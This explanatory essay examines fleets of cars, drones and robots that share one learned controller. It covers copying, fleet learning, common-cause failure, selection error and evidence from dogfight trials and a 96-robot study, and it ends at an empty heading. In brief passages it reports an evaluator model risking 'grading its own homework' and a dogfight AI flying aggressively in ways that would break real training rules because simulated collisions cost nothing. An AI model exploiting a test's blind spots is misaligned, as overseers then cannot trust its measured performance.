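# One learned pilot for a whole fleet of aircraft or vehicles, and the risks of copying it

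## What does it mean for a whole fleet to share one pilot?

A fleet of driverless cars or uncrewed aircraft shares one pilot when every vehicle runs the same decision-making software. This software, called a controller, uses data from the vehicle's sensors to choose what the vehicle does next. Firms that sell controllers for aircraft often call them AI pilots. Engineers wrote the rules for older autopilots by hand. A learned controller gets its behaviour from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the software over many recorded or simulated examples until its choices score well on some measure.

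Learned controllers already drive paying passengers. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports more than 200 million miles without a human driver. The US Air Force is testing AI pilots in its Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, whose jet-powered drones are meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. Because software can be copied exactly, every vehicle in a fleet can in principle run the best controller trained for that fleet from the day it is installed. But copying also gives every vehicle the controller's defects and makes the whole fleet dependent on whoever supplies, updates and tests the software.

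### From sensor readings to actions

The technical name for a learned controller is a policy, meaning a function from observations to actions. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study in which up to 96 robots practised handling jobs such as packing phones, writes the policy as

πθ(Aₜ | oₜ, g)

Here oₜ stands for what the robot observes at time t (camera images and readings of its own joints), g for an instruction in words, and Aₜ for the short run of actions to carry out next. The expression gives the probability of each possible run of actions, given the observation and the instruction. The last symbol, θ, stands for the policy's parameters, which are the only part of the policy that training changes. In a neural network, these are mostly weights. The network multiplies the numbers from the sensors by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function and passes the results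 to the next layer, until the final layer outputs the actions.

In practice θ is a file, so anyone who has it can copy it exactly to any number of vehicles, which isn't possible with a human pilot's skill. Given identical inputs, every copy computes the same action, or the same probabilities for each action if the policy chooses at random.

The file is hard to read, though. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, gives the example of a network whose thousands of weights do basic arithmetic that no engineer can trace back to the requirements for the aircraft. An engineer who suspects a defect can't find it by reading the weights, as they might find a faulty line in an ordinary program, and has to find it by testing, either before the copies go out or after.

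A fleet's shared pilot can contain more than one network. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component that fuses data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), and a slower one that interprets odd scenes, such as a vehicle on fire ahead. A decoder then predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths for the car. The full model is too big to run on board, so Waymo trains a smaller "student" to imitate the large "teacher", and each car carries a copy of the student. A separate layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Tesla prefers a single "end-to-end" network, while most rivals separate perception, planning and control, according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. With either design, every car on a given version gets the same parts,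 including any layer that checks the paths.

### Mission autonomy and flight software

Military drone programmes split the pilot's job between two pieces of software. Flight software, which some sources call flight autonomy or platform autonomy, keeps the aircraft stable and airworthy and carries out basic operations such as taking off, following a flight path and landing (*Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). Mission autonomy makes the tactical decisions, such as how to get round a no-fly zone, how to respond to something unexpected, or how to carry out a basic direction from a pilot in a crewed aircraft. Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, whose Air Force unit is working out how to use the drones, calls mission autonomy "essentially the pilot in the seat" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*. When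 a human orders a take-off, the mission autonomy gives the command and the flight software gets the aircraft into the air.

The two programs can be separated in practice. On 24 February 2026, a drone built by Anduril flew a series of tests under Shield AI's mission autonomy program, Hivemind. It then switched in mid-air to Anduril's own program, Lattice, and flew the same test points again, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. One mission program can also move between aircraft types. Bradley (2026), in *Beyond the Airframe*, puts the number of platforms with Hivemind on board at more than 20, though he works for Shield AI, so this is the vendor's own count.

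A fleet that shares a pilot may therefore consist of aircraft that look nothing alike. Flight software that works correctly gives only partial protection against a bad pilot, since it can keep an aircraft steady while the mission autonomy steers it into an ambush.

### Copying, pooling and the learning loop

Advocates of the shared pilot tend to treat two claims as one. Avgeekery's *Artificial Intelligence Has Potential to Become More Capable Than Human Pilots* quotes Brandon Tseng, Shield AI's president, as saying, "You always have the best AI pilot on an aircraft at any given time." He immediately went on to discuss "fleet learning".

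Engineers can give every aircraft the best pilot by training one controller and copying it to each vehicle. The fleet doesn't need to record anything. Even if engineers trained the controller entirely in simulation and never improved it, each vehicle would still fly as well as the software allows.

Pooling means using the experience of many vehicles to train the next version of the controller. The vehicles don't need to run identical copies. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, robots assigned to the same task could run different versions of the policy during learning and still add their records to a common store. Claims about copying and pooling also need different evidence. A file can certainly be copied exactly, but it is an open question whether the controller suits each vehicle and place it goes to. The claim that records from more vehicles produce a better controller is empirical, and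 it could be true for one task and false for another.

Fleet learning is a loop in which vehicles pool their data and each receives a copy of the policy trained on it. The vehicles first record what they encounter. *Diagnosing the Long Tail*, from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, cites daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles. Most such data shows nothing new, so software has to select the useful records. At Waymo, a model called the Critic flags poor driving, and rider feedback adds more cases. People or programs then label what each record contains and whether things went well. Finally, engineers retrain the policy, test the new version and, if it passes, release it to the fleet.

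When Waymo retrains its driver, it generates better alternatives to what the car did in each event the Critic flagged, and trains on those. The new version then drives in simulation, where the Critic checks the fixes. Waymo puts it on the road only after confirming "the absence of unreasonable risk" under its safety framework. This is Waymo's own account, and it doesn't include the number of candidate versions that fail that last check.

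The robot study used failures to choose which successes to emphasize in training. Its human operators marked each attempt only as a success or a failure. When a robot failed, the system took up to three seconds of observations from shortly before the end of the attempt and searched the fleet's successful attempts for stretches with similar camera images and joint positions. Those stretches then came up more often in training, but the failed actions never served as examples. One robot's mistake could therefore give more weight to a good example that a different robot had recorded. The updated policy then went back to the fleet.

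### A controller frozen between releases

The vehicles in a fleet normally don't learn while operating. The manufacturer trains their shared controller on its own computers, and the controller stays fixed between releases.

Aviation comes close to requiring that learned systems stay fixed while in use. As an industry speaker named Ford says in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, "They don't learn on the aircraft." The FAA distinguishes "learned AI", which is static in use, from "learning AI", which keeps changing in operation. A designer of learned AI may record flights and train a new version on them, but each version has to go through safety assurance again. With learning AI nobody can qualify every version, and the FAA regards it as a subject for research. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a draft standard for machine learning in aviation, admits only models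 that developers have trained offline on examples with known answers. It also excludes functions whose failure would count as hazardous or catastrophic, so it would not cover a learned pilot for an airliner.

A car that handles unusual roadworks badly will therefore do no better an hour later, and neither will any other car in the fleet, until the next release. The timing of that release depends largely on testing, since the FAA notes that the need to assure each update limits how often a designer can send one. Military developers hope to move quickly, and Bradley says that an autonomy upgrade can happen in weeks while a hardware upgrade takes years. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, robots received updated policies while they were still collecting data, which is closer to continuous learning, but they worked in a laboratory, where mishandling a phone box injures no one.

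### What else the vehicles have in common

A defect in the weights is present in every vehicle that runs that version. Such a defect can come from the training data. EASA (2026), a paper the European Union's aviation regulator prepared for a conference of civil aviation authorities, states that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". If the training records contain no flooded underpass, or label one as clear road, the next version is likely to have the same flaw. A quite different network trained on the same records may have it too, so replacing the controller does not always remove the flaw.

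Maps are another source of shared error. Waymo treats its detailed maps as one more input alongside the sensors, and updates them continuously. A wrong entry reaches every car that drives through that place, though a car's own sensors may contradict it.

Vehicles also need a rule for what to do when the controller finds no safe way forward, such as pulling over and waiting for help. One waiting car blocks a lane, but when a blackout puts out the traffic lights across a city, the same rule can leave a large part of the fleet waiting. Robotaxis have already stalled together in much this way. The waiting cars may then all need a person's help, and a company with enough remote operators for the scattered requests of an ordinary day will not have enough when the whole fleet needs help within ten minutes.

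How much a fleet depends on its servers varies with the design. Waymo's student model runs on board, so the car can choose its next move without a distant computer, though it may need a connection for bookings or for help from staff. The robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* sent their observations to shared cloud computers, which sent back actions. In the 96-robot run, a local fault occurred every 22 minutes on average, but only 1.3% of total robot time was lost to faults because the system restarted the affected parts while the other robots kept working. That figure covers only local faults, and a breakdown of the shared computers or the link to them could have stopped all 96 robots.

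The update channel can cause problems even when everything else works. It delivers a bad release as efficiently as a good one, and an intruder who controls it can reach every vehicle that accepts its updates. If the channel goes down, engineers cannot send the fleet a repair they have already finished.

A pilot may also share an underlying model with the systems that evaluate it. Waymo builds its driving software, its simulator and its Critic on the same model, and warns that without a robust Critic the driving software risks "grading its own homework". Because of this common origin, nobody should assume that the Critic and the driving software err independently, though the Critic may still catch the driving software's mistakes.

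### Shared flaws, common triggers and common-cause failure

A shared flaw is a defect present in every vehicle because they all run the same software. It is like a misprint in a cookbook that lists a tablespoon of salt for a cake instead of a teaspoon. Every copy has the error, but it ruins cakes on different days in different kitchens, and readers who don't bake that cake never discover it.

A common trigger is an event that reaches many vehicles at once, such as a power cut, a lost server connection or jamming (radio noise that drowns out the signals a vehicle relies on). An everyday example is heavy overnight snow, which makes half an office late the next morning, whatever car each person drives.

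In a common-cause failure, several units fail from the same cause, so their failures are not independent. For example, someone sets two alarm clocks for an early flight and plugs both into the same socket. The second clock still works if the first one breaks, but a blown fuse stops both.

Either a shared flaw or a common trigger can cause common-cause failure on its own, but the combination is worse. Without a common trigger, a shared flaw might show up in one car this week and another next month, which gives engineers time to notice the pattern and send out a fix. A common trigger can expose the flaw in every car on the same afternoon.

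Human drivers and pilots differ in training, experience and how well they slept, so an airline can learn little about its other pilots from one pilot's lapse. Copies of a program don't differ in these ways. Jensen says that his unit treats drone software much as it would a student pilot, starting with whether it can stay in its airspace and avoid other aircraft. The comparison works for the order of the lessons but not for the result, because a student's pass shows only that one student can fly, while a program's pass, along with any fault the test missed, applies to every copy. The FAA objects to such comparisons altogether, partly because they suggest that software will malfunction as a person would, when its malfunctions are "notably different".

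Still, human crews can also share errors, because crews on the same aircraft type learn from the same manuals, practise in similar simulators and use the same checklists. If a manual prescribes the wrong response to a warning light, every crew that follows it will respond wrongly, and the most disciplined crews will do so most reliably. But people also vary. Some will misremember the instruction, distrust it, or notice that the aircraft is not behaving as the manual says it should. This variation causes many accidents, but it also prevents a single bad instruction from misleading every crew.

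## Why might every aircraft fly as well as the best one?

Engineers can load their best learned controller into every aircraft in a fleet, whereas an air force with a hundred human pilots can put its best one in only one aircraft at a time. The other ninety-nine can study and practise what that pilot does, but most will never fly as well. People from quite different fields have made differing versions of this argument since the mid-2010s.

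### Who made the argument

In October 2015, a reporter asked Elon Musk how Tesla's new Autopilot differed from other carmakers' driver assistance. He answered, "When one car learns something, they all learn it" (Fehrenbacher, 2015, *How Tesla is ushering in the age of the learning car*). He also called each driver who used the system an "expert trainer". The process was slower than he implied, because what one car recorded could reach the others only through a later software release.

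In *The Future of Work*, Sebastian Thrun tells a similar story about Google's self-driving car, whose development he led. The first time a car came across a couch on the highway, its software couldn't handle it and the human safety driver took over. A few days later, every car had software that could. Thrun contrasts this with a tired driver who drifts out of lane, gets a scare and may learn from it, while other drivers have to make the same mistake themselves. The cars all benefit from one car's mistake, he writes, "courtesy of the people programming them". Thrun thereby acknowledges that the engineers learned from the couch and then changed the cars.

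The magazine The New Atlantis objected that people share lessons too, because anyone who teaches someone to drive draws on their own experience. That is true, but an instructor's warning reaches one pupil at a time, and the pupil may forget it. A more serious difficulty is that one lesson may cover little. Robohub's *The paradox on robocar accidents* argues that when a car fails to see or understand something on the road, learning about that error usually reveals little about other errors of the same class. For example, a fix for couches on the road may not help with a ladder that has fallen off a van.

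Yuval Noah Harari (2018), in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, names two abilities that humans lack, "connectivity and updatability". If the World Health Organization identifies a new disease, it can't update every human doctor at once, but it could update billions of AI doctors within a split second. Harari concludes that in some lines of work it might make sense to replace all the humans, even if some of them still do a better job than the machines. His argument therefore only requires a controller that makes the workforce as a whole better than it was.

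Geoffrey Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, explains why digital systems can do this and brains can't. A digital model runs identically on different pieces of hardware. What a brain learns depends on that particular brain, so a person can pass it on only by getting someone else to imitate them, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process". Thousands of identical copies can each study different data and then average the changes to their weights. In symbols, if N copies start from the same parameters θ and copy i would change them by Δθᵢ, the new parameters are

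θ_new = θ + (1/N)(Δθ₁ + Δθ₂ + … + Δθ_N)

Every copy has then learned something from all N sets of data. Hinton was thinking of chatbots rather than aircraft. The car fleets in the previous section mostly send records back to the company, which does the training on its own computers, but this serves the same purpose.

Col. Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the purchase of the US Air Force's drone wingmen, has made a similar argument for military aircraft. In February 2026 the service announced that both of its prototype drones had accepted mission autonomy software from outside suppliers through the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned interface between such software and the aircraft. In a statement reported by Air Force Times, Helfrich said the Air Force could now rapidly deploy "the best algorithms" on "any A-GRA compliant platform", whichever company wrote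 the software. His claim covers aircraft from different makers, whereas Musk and Thrun were talking about one company's cars, which are all much alike.

### The premises

None of these people set the argument out in full. A complete version needs at least five premises:

1. Copies of a controller are exact.
2. Controllers have an order, from worst to best.
3. Tests can identify the one at the top.
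4. That controller is the best in every airframe and on every mission.
5. It stays the best once opponents have adapted to it.

Therefore, every aircraft can fly as well as the best one. If one of the last four premises is false, the fleet can still share a good pilot, but that pilot may be wrong for some of the aircraft.

The premise about copies is the most secure, because a file can be copied exactly. But the best controller a company has trained may not be the one it copies. Waymo's cars, for instance, carry a smaller student model instead of the full one. The copies of the student are exact, but the student itself learned by imitating the larger model, which Hinton contrasts with copying, and it may have lost some skill in the process.

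### Best on average and worst on some aircraft

Drone racing is an unusually clear test of whether one controller can be best on every aircraft. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to fly small four-propeller drones through seven gates on a figure-eight track. The two drones were a 3-inch and a 5-inch model. The smaller one has about half as much thrust for its weight as the larger one, and its motors spin roughly 50% faster.

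The researchers trained nine networks in simulation. Four learned on a model of the 3-inch drone and four on a model of the 5-inch drone, with the drone's physical properties varied at random by 0%, 10%, 20% or 30%. This variation, called domain randomization, is meant to keep a network from relying on the simulator being exactly right. The ninth, general network learned on a much wider range of imaginary drones that included both real ones. Each network then flew 1,000 simulated runs of up to 12 seconds on each drone.

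The table gives the average number of gates passed per run for three of the nine. The last column is calculated from those figures for an imagined fleet in which nine out of ten drones are the 5-inch model.

| Network | On the 5-inch drone | On the 3-inch drone | Fleet average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the 5-inch drone, 0% variation | 59 | 1 | 53.2 |
| General | 52 | 40 | 50.8 |
| Tuned to the 3-inch drone, 0% variation | 2 | 46 | 6.4 |

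In this fleet, the network tuned to the 5-inch drone has the highest average score of the nine controllers, but it crashed in every simulated run on the 3-inch drone. Choosing a pilot for the whole fleet by average score would therefore mean crashing the 3-inch drones, which make up a tenth of the fleet. The general network has the highest average only when 3-inch drones make up more than about 15% of the fleet, so the ranking depends on the mix of drones as well as on the controllers. The same arithmetic applies if the columns stand for clear weather and fog, or for missions with and without jamming.

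The networks' ranking can also change between simulation and real flight. On the 3-inch drone, the network trained with no variation had the highest simulated score of the nine networks, but it performed worst of the five that Ferede and colleagues flew. It passed 5, 5 and 7 gates in three real flights, while the network trained with 10% variation passed 39, 39 and 38.

The network trained with 10% variation performed almost the same across three flights that ran from a full battery to a nearly empty one. Ordinary differences between aircraft of the same type may therefore matter little. The general network also flew both real drones successfully, though more slowly than the best specialist. One pilot can probably fly a whole mixed fleet, but with somewhat worse performance on each type.

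These networks sent commands straight to the motors, where differences between airframes matter most. The mission autonomy on a drone wingman leaves stability to flight software written for that aircraft, so moving it from one type to another should be easier. But the February 2026 announcement doesn't show that the best algorithm for one drone is also the best for the other. General Atomics, which makes one of the two, said that a person on the ground sent commands for more than four hours and that the aircraft followed them accurately. That is good evidence that the interface works, but it doesn't test tactics, which may need to change for an aircraft that turns more slowly or carries a different sensor.

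### The apparent best and the real best

Even if one type of aircraft flies one type of mission, so that controllers have a true ranking from best to worst, the buyer still has to find the best one, and test results depend partly on luck. A controller may score well because it started in an easy position or because its opponent made a mistake.

If pilots' skill follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best of 10 candidates is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which is better than about 94% of all possible candidates. The best of 100 is about 2.5 standard deviations above. Copying the best candidate to every aircraft brings the whole fleet to that candidate's level, whereas a fleet of assorted pilots performs at their average.

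With noisy tests, a candidate's score is its true skill plus luck:

score = skill + noise

If the noise has the same spread as the skill, the scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1), or about 1.41. The top score among 10 candidates is then on average 1.54 × 1.41 ≈ 2.18 above the mean. Skill and luck contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average half of that lead is skill, and the top scorer's skill is about 1.09 above the mean.

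More generally, if σ is the spread of true skill, τ the spread of the noise, and m the average position of the best of n candidates (1.54 for n = 10), the expected skill of the winner is

m × σ² / √(σ² + τ²)

This is selection error. It occurs even when the test is fair to every candidate, because the top-scoring candidate tends to be lucky as well as good.

Copying still makes sense despite selection error. A pilot at 1.09 is better than about 86% of candidates, and a fleet of such pilots would easily outperform a mixed one. But the buyer will expect a pilot at 2.18, and may give the fleet missions that only a pilot that good should fly.

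A buyer with 100 test flights could fly 100 candidates once each or 10 candidates ten times each. Testing more candidates finds a better pilot, with an expected skill of about 1.77 rather than 1.47. However, the winner of the first plan will appear to have a skill of 3.55, twice the real figure, while the winner of the second will appear to have a skill of 1.61, which is close to the truth. The first plan is therefore better for finding the strongest pilot, but a buyer who must also decide whether that pilot is safe enough to put in every aircraft needs something more like the second, or a fresh round of tests for the winner.

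The bell curve is an assumption. *Chess players' fame versus their merit* (2015) found that skill among titled chess players, computed from their ratings, looks roughly normal, but skill among controllers might not. If several companies train controllers by similar methods on similar data, their true skills could be close, and then most of the difference in their test scores would be due to luck.

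Manfred von Richthofen, the "Red Baron", had 80 credited victories in the First World War, more than any other German pilot. In *Theory of aces*, Simkin and Roychowdhury asked how surprising that total would be if all German fighter pilots had been equally skilled. Those pilots had 6,759 credited victories and 810 defeats (pilots killed or captured), so the chance of defeat in a recorded engagement was about 0.107. With equal skill, any one pilot's chance of winning 80 in a row would be (1 − 0.107)⁸⁰, or roughly 1 in 8,500, and the chance that at least one of the 2,894 pilots would do so is about 29%.

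That calculation assumes that everyone fights until defeated, but many pilots hardly fought at all. The paper therefore also estimates how much skill varied, using the rate at which pilots with different numbers of victories lost their next fight. It concludes that Richthofen's skill was most likely in the top 27%. If the German air force could have copied him, it would probably have gained a fleet of good pilots, though it might have overlooked hundreds of others who were just as skilled.

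### What the dogfights measured

Claims that AI pilots match or beat human ones rest largely on dogfights, which are close-range fights between aircraft within sight of each other. The best known was the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials, held in August 2020 by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. An AI agent from Heron Systems, a small Maryland contractor, beat an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign "Banger", by five bouts to none, according to Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that hosted the event. Banger flew in a virtual reality simulator (DARPA, 2020), so no real aircraft took part.

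Heron's agent was selected in this way. Eight teams first flew against five algorithms written by the laboratory. They then met one another in a round robin, and the top four entered a knockout to decide which would face the human, according to Janes' *Heron Systems' AI defeats human pilot in US DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials*. A knockout works well if a better agent usually beats a worse one. But if agent A tends to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A, the winner depends partly on who meets whom, and "the best" has no clear meaning.

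Five bouts are also too few to show how large the edge was. A pilot who wins 55% of bouts in the long run will win five in a row about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), so the score alone can't rule out an edge that small. The way the bouts went suggests a larger one. In the last bout, Banger changed his approach and used hard turns to open up some distance. He still lost without getting a single shot on target, according to Sandboxx's *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*.

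The same article reports that Heron's agent flew so aggressively head-on that human pilots said it would have broken the rules for a real training fight. A person who has learned to avoid collisions may be at a disadvantage in a simulator where collisions hurt nobody. Verdict compared the guns-only contest to a Second World War dogfight. *AlphaDogfight Trials*, the laboratory's technical account, describes a more modest purpose than the headlines did, which was to find out whether AI agents could learn basic fighter manoeuvres. *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the wider programme planned to continue with two small aircraft, one propeller-driven and one jet-powered, to learn how their abilities differed. The programme's planners evidently didn't assume that what worked in one airframe would work in the next.

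Tests then moved to a real jet, the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified so that AI software can fly it. The Air Force held the first real dogfight between an AI-flown F-16 and a human-flown one in September 2023, but officials wouldn't say who won, according to Defense One's *AI-powered F-16 impresses ride-along SECAF in dogfight*. On 2 May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A's front seat for an hour while it fought a crewed F-16. Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that the jet reached more than 550 miles an hour.

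A few days later, Kendall said the AI had fought "roughly an even fight" against a pilot with 2,000 or 3,000 hours of experience, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He thought the AI would have done better against someone less experienced, but said it wasn't yet ready to deploy. The flight tried three versions of the software in 10 to 12 situations, with simulated missiles and gunfire. If the versions shared the situations evenly, each had about four. That is enough to show that the software can compete with a skilled pilot, but far too few to rank the three versions.

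By July 2026 Kendall, who had left office, was making a stronger claim. At a discussion covered by Military Times, he recalled that both aircraft lost height in hard turns until they reached their 10,000-foot floor. Each time, the AI climbed and went straight back into the manoeuvre. He concluded that the AI was "already as good as our best pilots at this at least". His evidence was still the 2024 flight, whose human pilot was very good but not known to be among the best. The Air Force rates pilots with that many hours as "senior pilots", one step below its top grade. Kendall fairly limited his claim with the words "at this", which are easy to leave out when repeating it.

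### From a dogfight to a mission

A dogfight starts after the aircraft has found the enemy, or been found, and knows which aircraft is hostile. It doesn't test how well a controller handles that earlier work. Suppose a mission succeeds only if a drone finds its target and then wins the fight. Controller A finds the target 60% of the time and wins 90% of its fights, so it succeeds in 54% of missions. Controller B finds the target 90% of the time and wins 70% of its fights, so it succeeds in 63% of missions, but a series of dogfights would rank it below A.

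The Air Force also wants its drone wingmen for jobs that involve little dogfighting, such as reconnaissance, strikes, electronic warfare and drawing enemy fire away from crewed fighters. A good decoy needs to look like a valuable target and be in the right place when the enemy fires. The best dogfighter might be a poor choice for that job, and a 5–0 score in dogfights doesn't measure how well it would do.

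Testing has begun to cover more of the mission. In April 2026 an AI agent flying the X-62A used live infrared sensor data to intercept a real T-38 jet, whereas earlier tests had used simulated target data. The aircraft made 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). The company builds both the agent and the sensor pod, and its announcement includes no comparison with human pilots or other agents. EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that engineers in a parallel test programme integrated another supplier's agent onto the X-62A. Testing controllers on the same aircraft could eventually allow fair comparisons between them.

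DARPA has also moved beyond its single test jet. In July 2026 it announced that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit, with a human pilot on board who could take back control by flipping a switch. DARPA (2026) quotes the programme's manager, Brig. Gen. James Valpiani, as saying that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs, and how far people can trust it, in the confusion of real war. He was referring to combat beyond visual range, where pilots are too far apart to see each other. The next stage is to involve several aircraft at once, so a controller will also need to work well with others, which a one-on-one dogfight can't measure.

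Even an accurate ranking may not last, because opponents adapt. Banger had one afternoon and five bouts to find a weakness, but an enemy in a long war would have months. A fleet's pilot would stay the best only if its makers improved it faster than opponents learned to beat it.

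## What is the evidence that fleets learn from shared experience?

Fleet learning is supposed to provide much of the improvement a shared pilot needs to stay ahead of its opponents or handle whatever it meets on city streets. *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the study of 96 robots, tested this directly by training one controller on the experience of fleets of different sizes and comparing the results on the same household and packing tasks. The public evidence from cars and combat aircraft is less direct.

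Roboticists had been pooling robots' experience for about a decade by then. In 2016, Google trained one shared network by having a group of robot arms practise grasping objects in parallel. Fleet-DAgger, from 2022, addressed how to divide a few human supervisors among many robots, a problem that comes with larger fleets. If a robot improves only when a person takes over and shows it the right movement, a fleet ten times as large needs roughly ten times as many people. The 96-robot study tried to remove that limit by letting the robots supply the good examples themselves.

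### How the robots learned from one another

The researchers, from Tsinghua University, the robot maker AgiBot and the company Infinigence AI, started with an existing model that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. They trained it on human demonstrations of each task. Robots then tried the tasks while people watched and took over when something went wrong. Further training on these corrections raised the average success rate over five tasks from 36.3% to 81.0%. People had done a good deal of teaching before the robots began to learn from their own attempts.

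From then on, nobody demonstrated or corrected anything. The robots learned through the loop outlined in the first section, which uses a clip from just before a failure to find similar stretches of successful attempts for extra training. The store of successes kept only recent attempts. Each clip ended a third of a second before the failed attempt did, because the last frames might show only the aftermath. The search could match a clip to a success in which the robot took up to twice as long to make the same movement. It usually kept the ten closest matches and added a second of action on either side of each. The robots switched to the updated policy after every 500 training steps.

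The extra training on matched stretches works through weights. Each one-second run of successful actions has a weight w, and the chance that training uses it is proportional to w. Every time a failure brings up a set of matches, the weight changes as follows:

w_new = 0.88 × w_old + overlap

The overlap is the share of that run, from 0 to 1, that lies inside a matched stretch. A newly stored run starts with a weight of 0.5. The weight of a run that matched every failure would approach 1/(1 − 0.88), or about 8.3, and training would use that run about 17 times as often as a new one. Once the robots stop failing at that point in the job, the weight shrinks by 12% with each later set of matches.

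The paper also gives a mathematical reason for concentrating on failures. Suppose a job consists of separate stages and stage k fails with probability φₖ. The chance of finishing the job is

J = (1 − φ₁)(1 − φ₂) … (1 − φₙ)

In this model, one small training step on a successful example of stage k raises J by an amount proportional to φₖ². A step on a stage that fails 20% of the time therefore raises J 16 times as much as a step on one that fails 5% of the time. This assumes that the stages don't affect one another, which is doubtful for a real job, since a badly placed manual can stop the lid of a phone's box from closing.

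An experiment with 16 robots learning to pack phones supports the idea more firmly. The full method reached 86.7%. When the researchers switched off the search for matches and trained evenly on all the stored successes, the policy reached only 64.2%, 15 points worse than before the robots began. Pooling successes without a good way of choosing among them made the fleet worse.

### What more robots added

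The five tasks were arranging flowers in a vase, folding a T-shirt, plugging in a charger and unplugging a phone, screwing a stool together, and packing a phone with its accessories, which took two to three minutes. The researchers ran 120 trials of each policy, 60 on each of two robots that had contributed no training data. The table gives the success rates that *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports before and after fleet learning, with the number of robots in brackets.

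| Task | Before | Smallest fleet | Largest fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower arrangement | 98.3% | 96.7% (4) | 99.2% (16) |
| Clothes folding | 85.8% | 83.3% (4) | 98.3% (16) |
| Phone charging | 60.0% | 40.0% (2) | 97.5% (16) |
| Stool assembly | 81.7% | 75.0% (8) | 93.3% (32) |
| Phone packaging | 79.2% | 50.8% (4) | 98.3% (96) |

Every task ended above its starting level with the largest fleet and below it with the smallest, although the largest fleet's gain in flower arrangement was a single extra success in 120 trials. Eight robots were still too few for stool assembly and for phone packaging, which stood at 70.8%, but four were enough to bring phone charging to 90%. The researchers suggest that a small fleet hadn't recorded enough different successes to match the failures it met. A company with only a few vehicles could therefore make its pilot worse by training it on their experience,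 and would need to test its pilot on other vehicles to notice.

In phone packaging, the task with the longest series of results, success rose from 86.7% with 16 robots to 92.5% with 32, 95.0% with 64 and 98.3% with 96. The gain from 16 to 96 is too large to attribute to chance in the trials, because the 95% confidence interval is about 79% to 92% for 16 robots and about 94% to 99.5% for 96. The gain from 64 to 96 is less certain, because it reflects six failures versus two, each in 120 trials. The intervals also don't account for chance variation in training. The study reports one trained policy for each fleet size, and a second training run with 64 robots might have scored somewhat higher or lower.

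Larger fleets also had more data. Each robot collected for the same length of time, so 96 robots supplied about six times as much experience as 16. The results therefore don't separate the benefit of more robots from that of more hours. The researchers could have separated them by running 16 robots for six times as long. The difference may not matter much to a company that needs data quickly. The 96 robots made 9,834 attempts in one working day, which would have taken a single robot at the same pace more than three months.

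The earlier stage, with human corrections, suggests that variety may matter as well as quantity. When the corrections came from one robot, success at phone charging fell from 15.8% to 0.8%, and at stool assembly from 63.3% to 1.7%. The researchers suspect that the policy had become fitted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. With four robots, the success rates rose to 59.2% and 80.0%. Eight robots did no better than four on either task, and with 16 robots stool assembly fell back to 63.3%. This may be because people couldn't supervise so many robots properly, which is the limit the researchers wanted to escape.

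In a rival method, a single robot also improved at phone packaging by practising for about 40 attempts while a person corrected it. The resulting policy succeeded in 85.0% of its trials, almost matching the 86.7% that 16 robots achieved without corrections from the same starting policy. Someone who needs only a modest gain might do better to have a person correct one robot. But the largest fleet beat the single robot on all five tasks, with a gap of 13 points on phone packaging.

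The study also compared the policy with people who operated the robots by remote control. Six operators packed the phone correctly in 75% of their trials on average, with individual rates from 25% to 95%. A policy that succeeds 98.3% of the time brings every robot at least to the level of the best operators, though they had only 20 trials each. This is good evidence for copying as well as for learning, on a task with no adversary.

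People still had to mark every outcome, reset the tables and watch for danger, and all 96 robots stopped for an hour while the operators had lunch. Success was also unusually easy to label, because a phone box is either packed and closed or it isn't. A car that arrives without a crash may still have cut off a cyclist on the way, so a fleet of cars that treated every completed trip as a success would learn some bad habits. AgiBot made the robots and took part in the research, and the paper reports no replication by an outside group.

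### From one body to another

Two robots of the same model differ slightly in calibration and wear, so an identical policy can perform differently on them. Before fleet learning, the policy for phone charging succeeded in 41 of 60 trials on one test robot and 31 of 60 on the other. After 16 other robots had pooled their experience, it succeeded in 58 and 59. The pooled experience therefore improved performance on robots that hadn't contributed to it, and nearly eliminated the difference between them.

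Sharing experience between robots of different designs is harder, and *Learning from Fleet Experience* leaves it to future work. Every robot in the paper had two arms of the same type, and each policy learned one task. The drone-racing work in the previous section comes closer to testing this, since a single general network flew drones of two sizes. But that network learned from simulated drones. It shows that one policy can control two bodies, but not whether flights recorded on the larger drone would have improved how the smaller one flew.

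How well experience transfers probably depends on what the policy controls. The packing robots' records consist of movements of particular joints, so a robot with a different number of joints couldn't simply copy them. A record of how a cyclist behaves at a junction should be useful to almost any car, whatever its brakes are like. Experience from mission autonomy may be more like the cyclist record than the joint movements, but some manoeuvres that succeeded in agile drones could still be unsuitable for heavier ones.

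### Do driving models improve with more driving?

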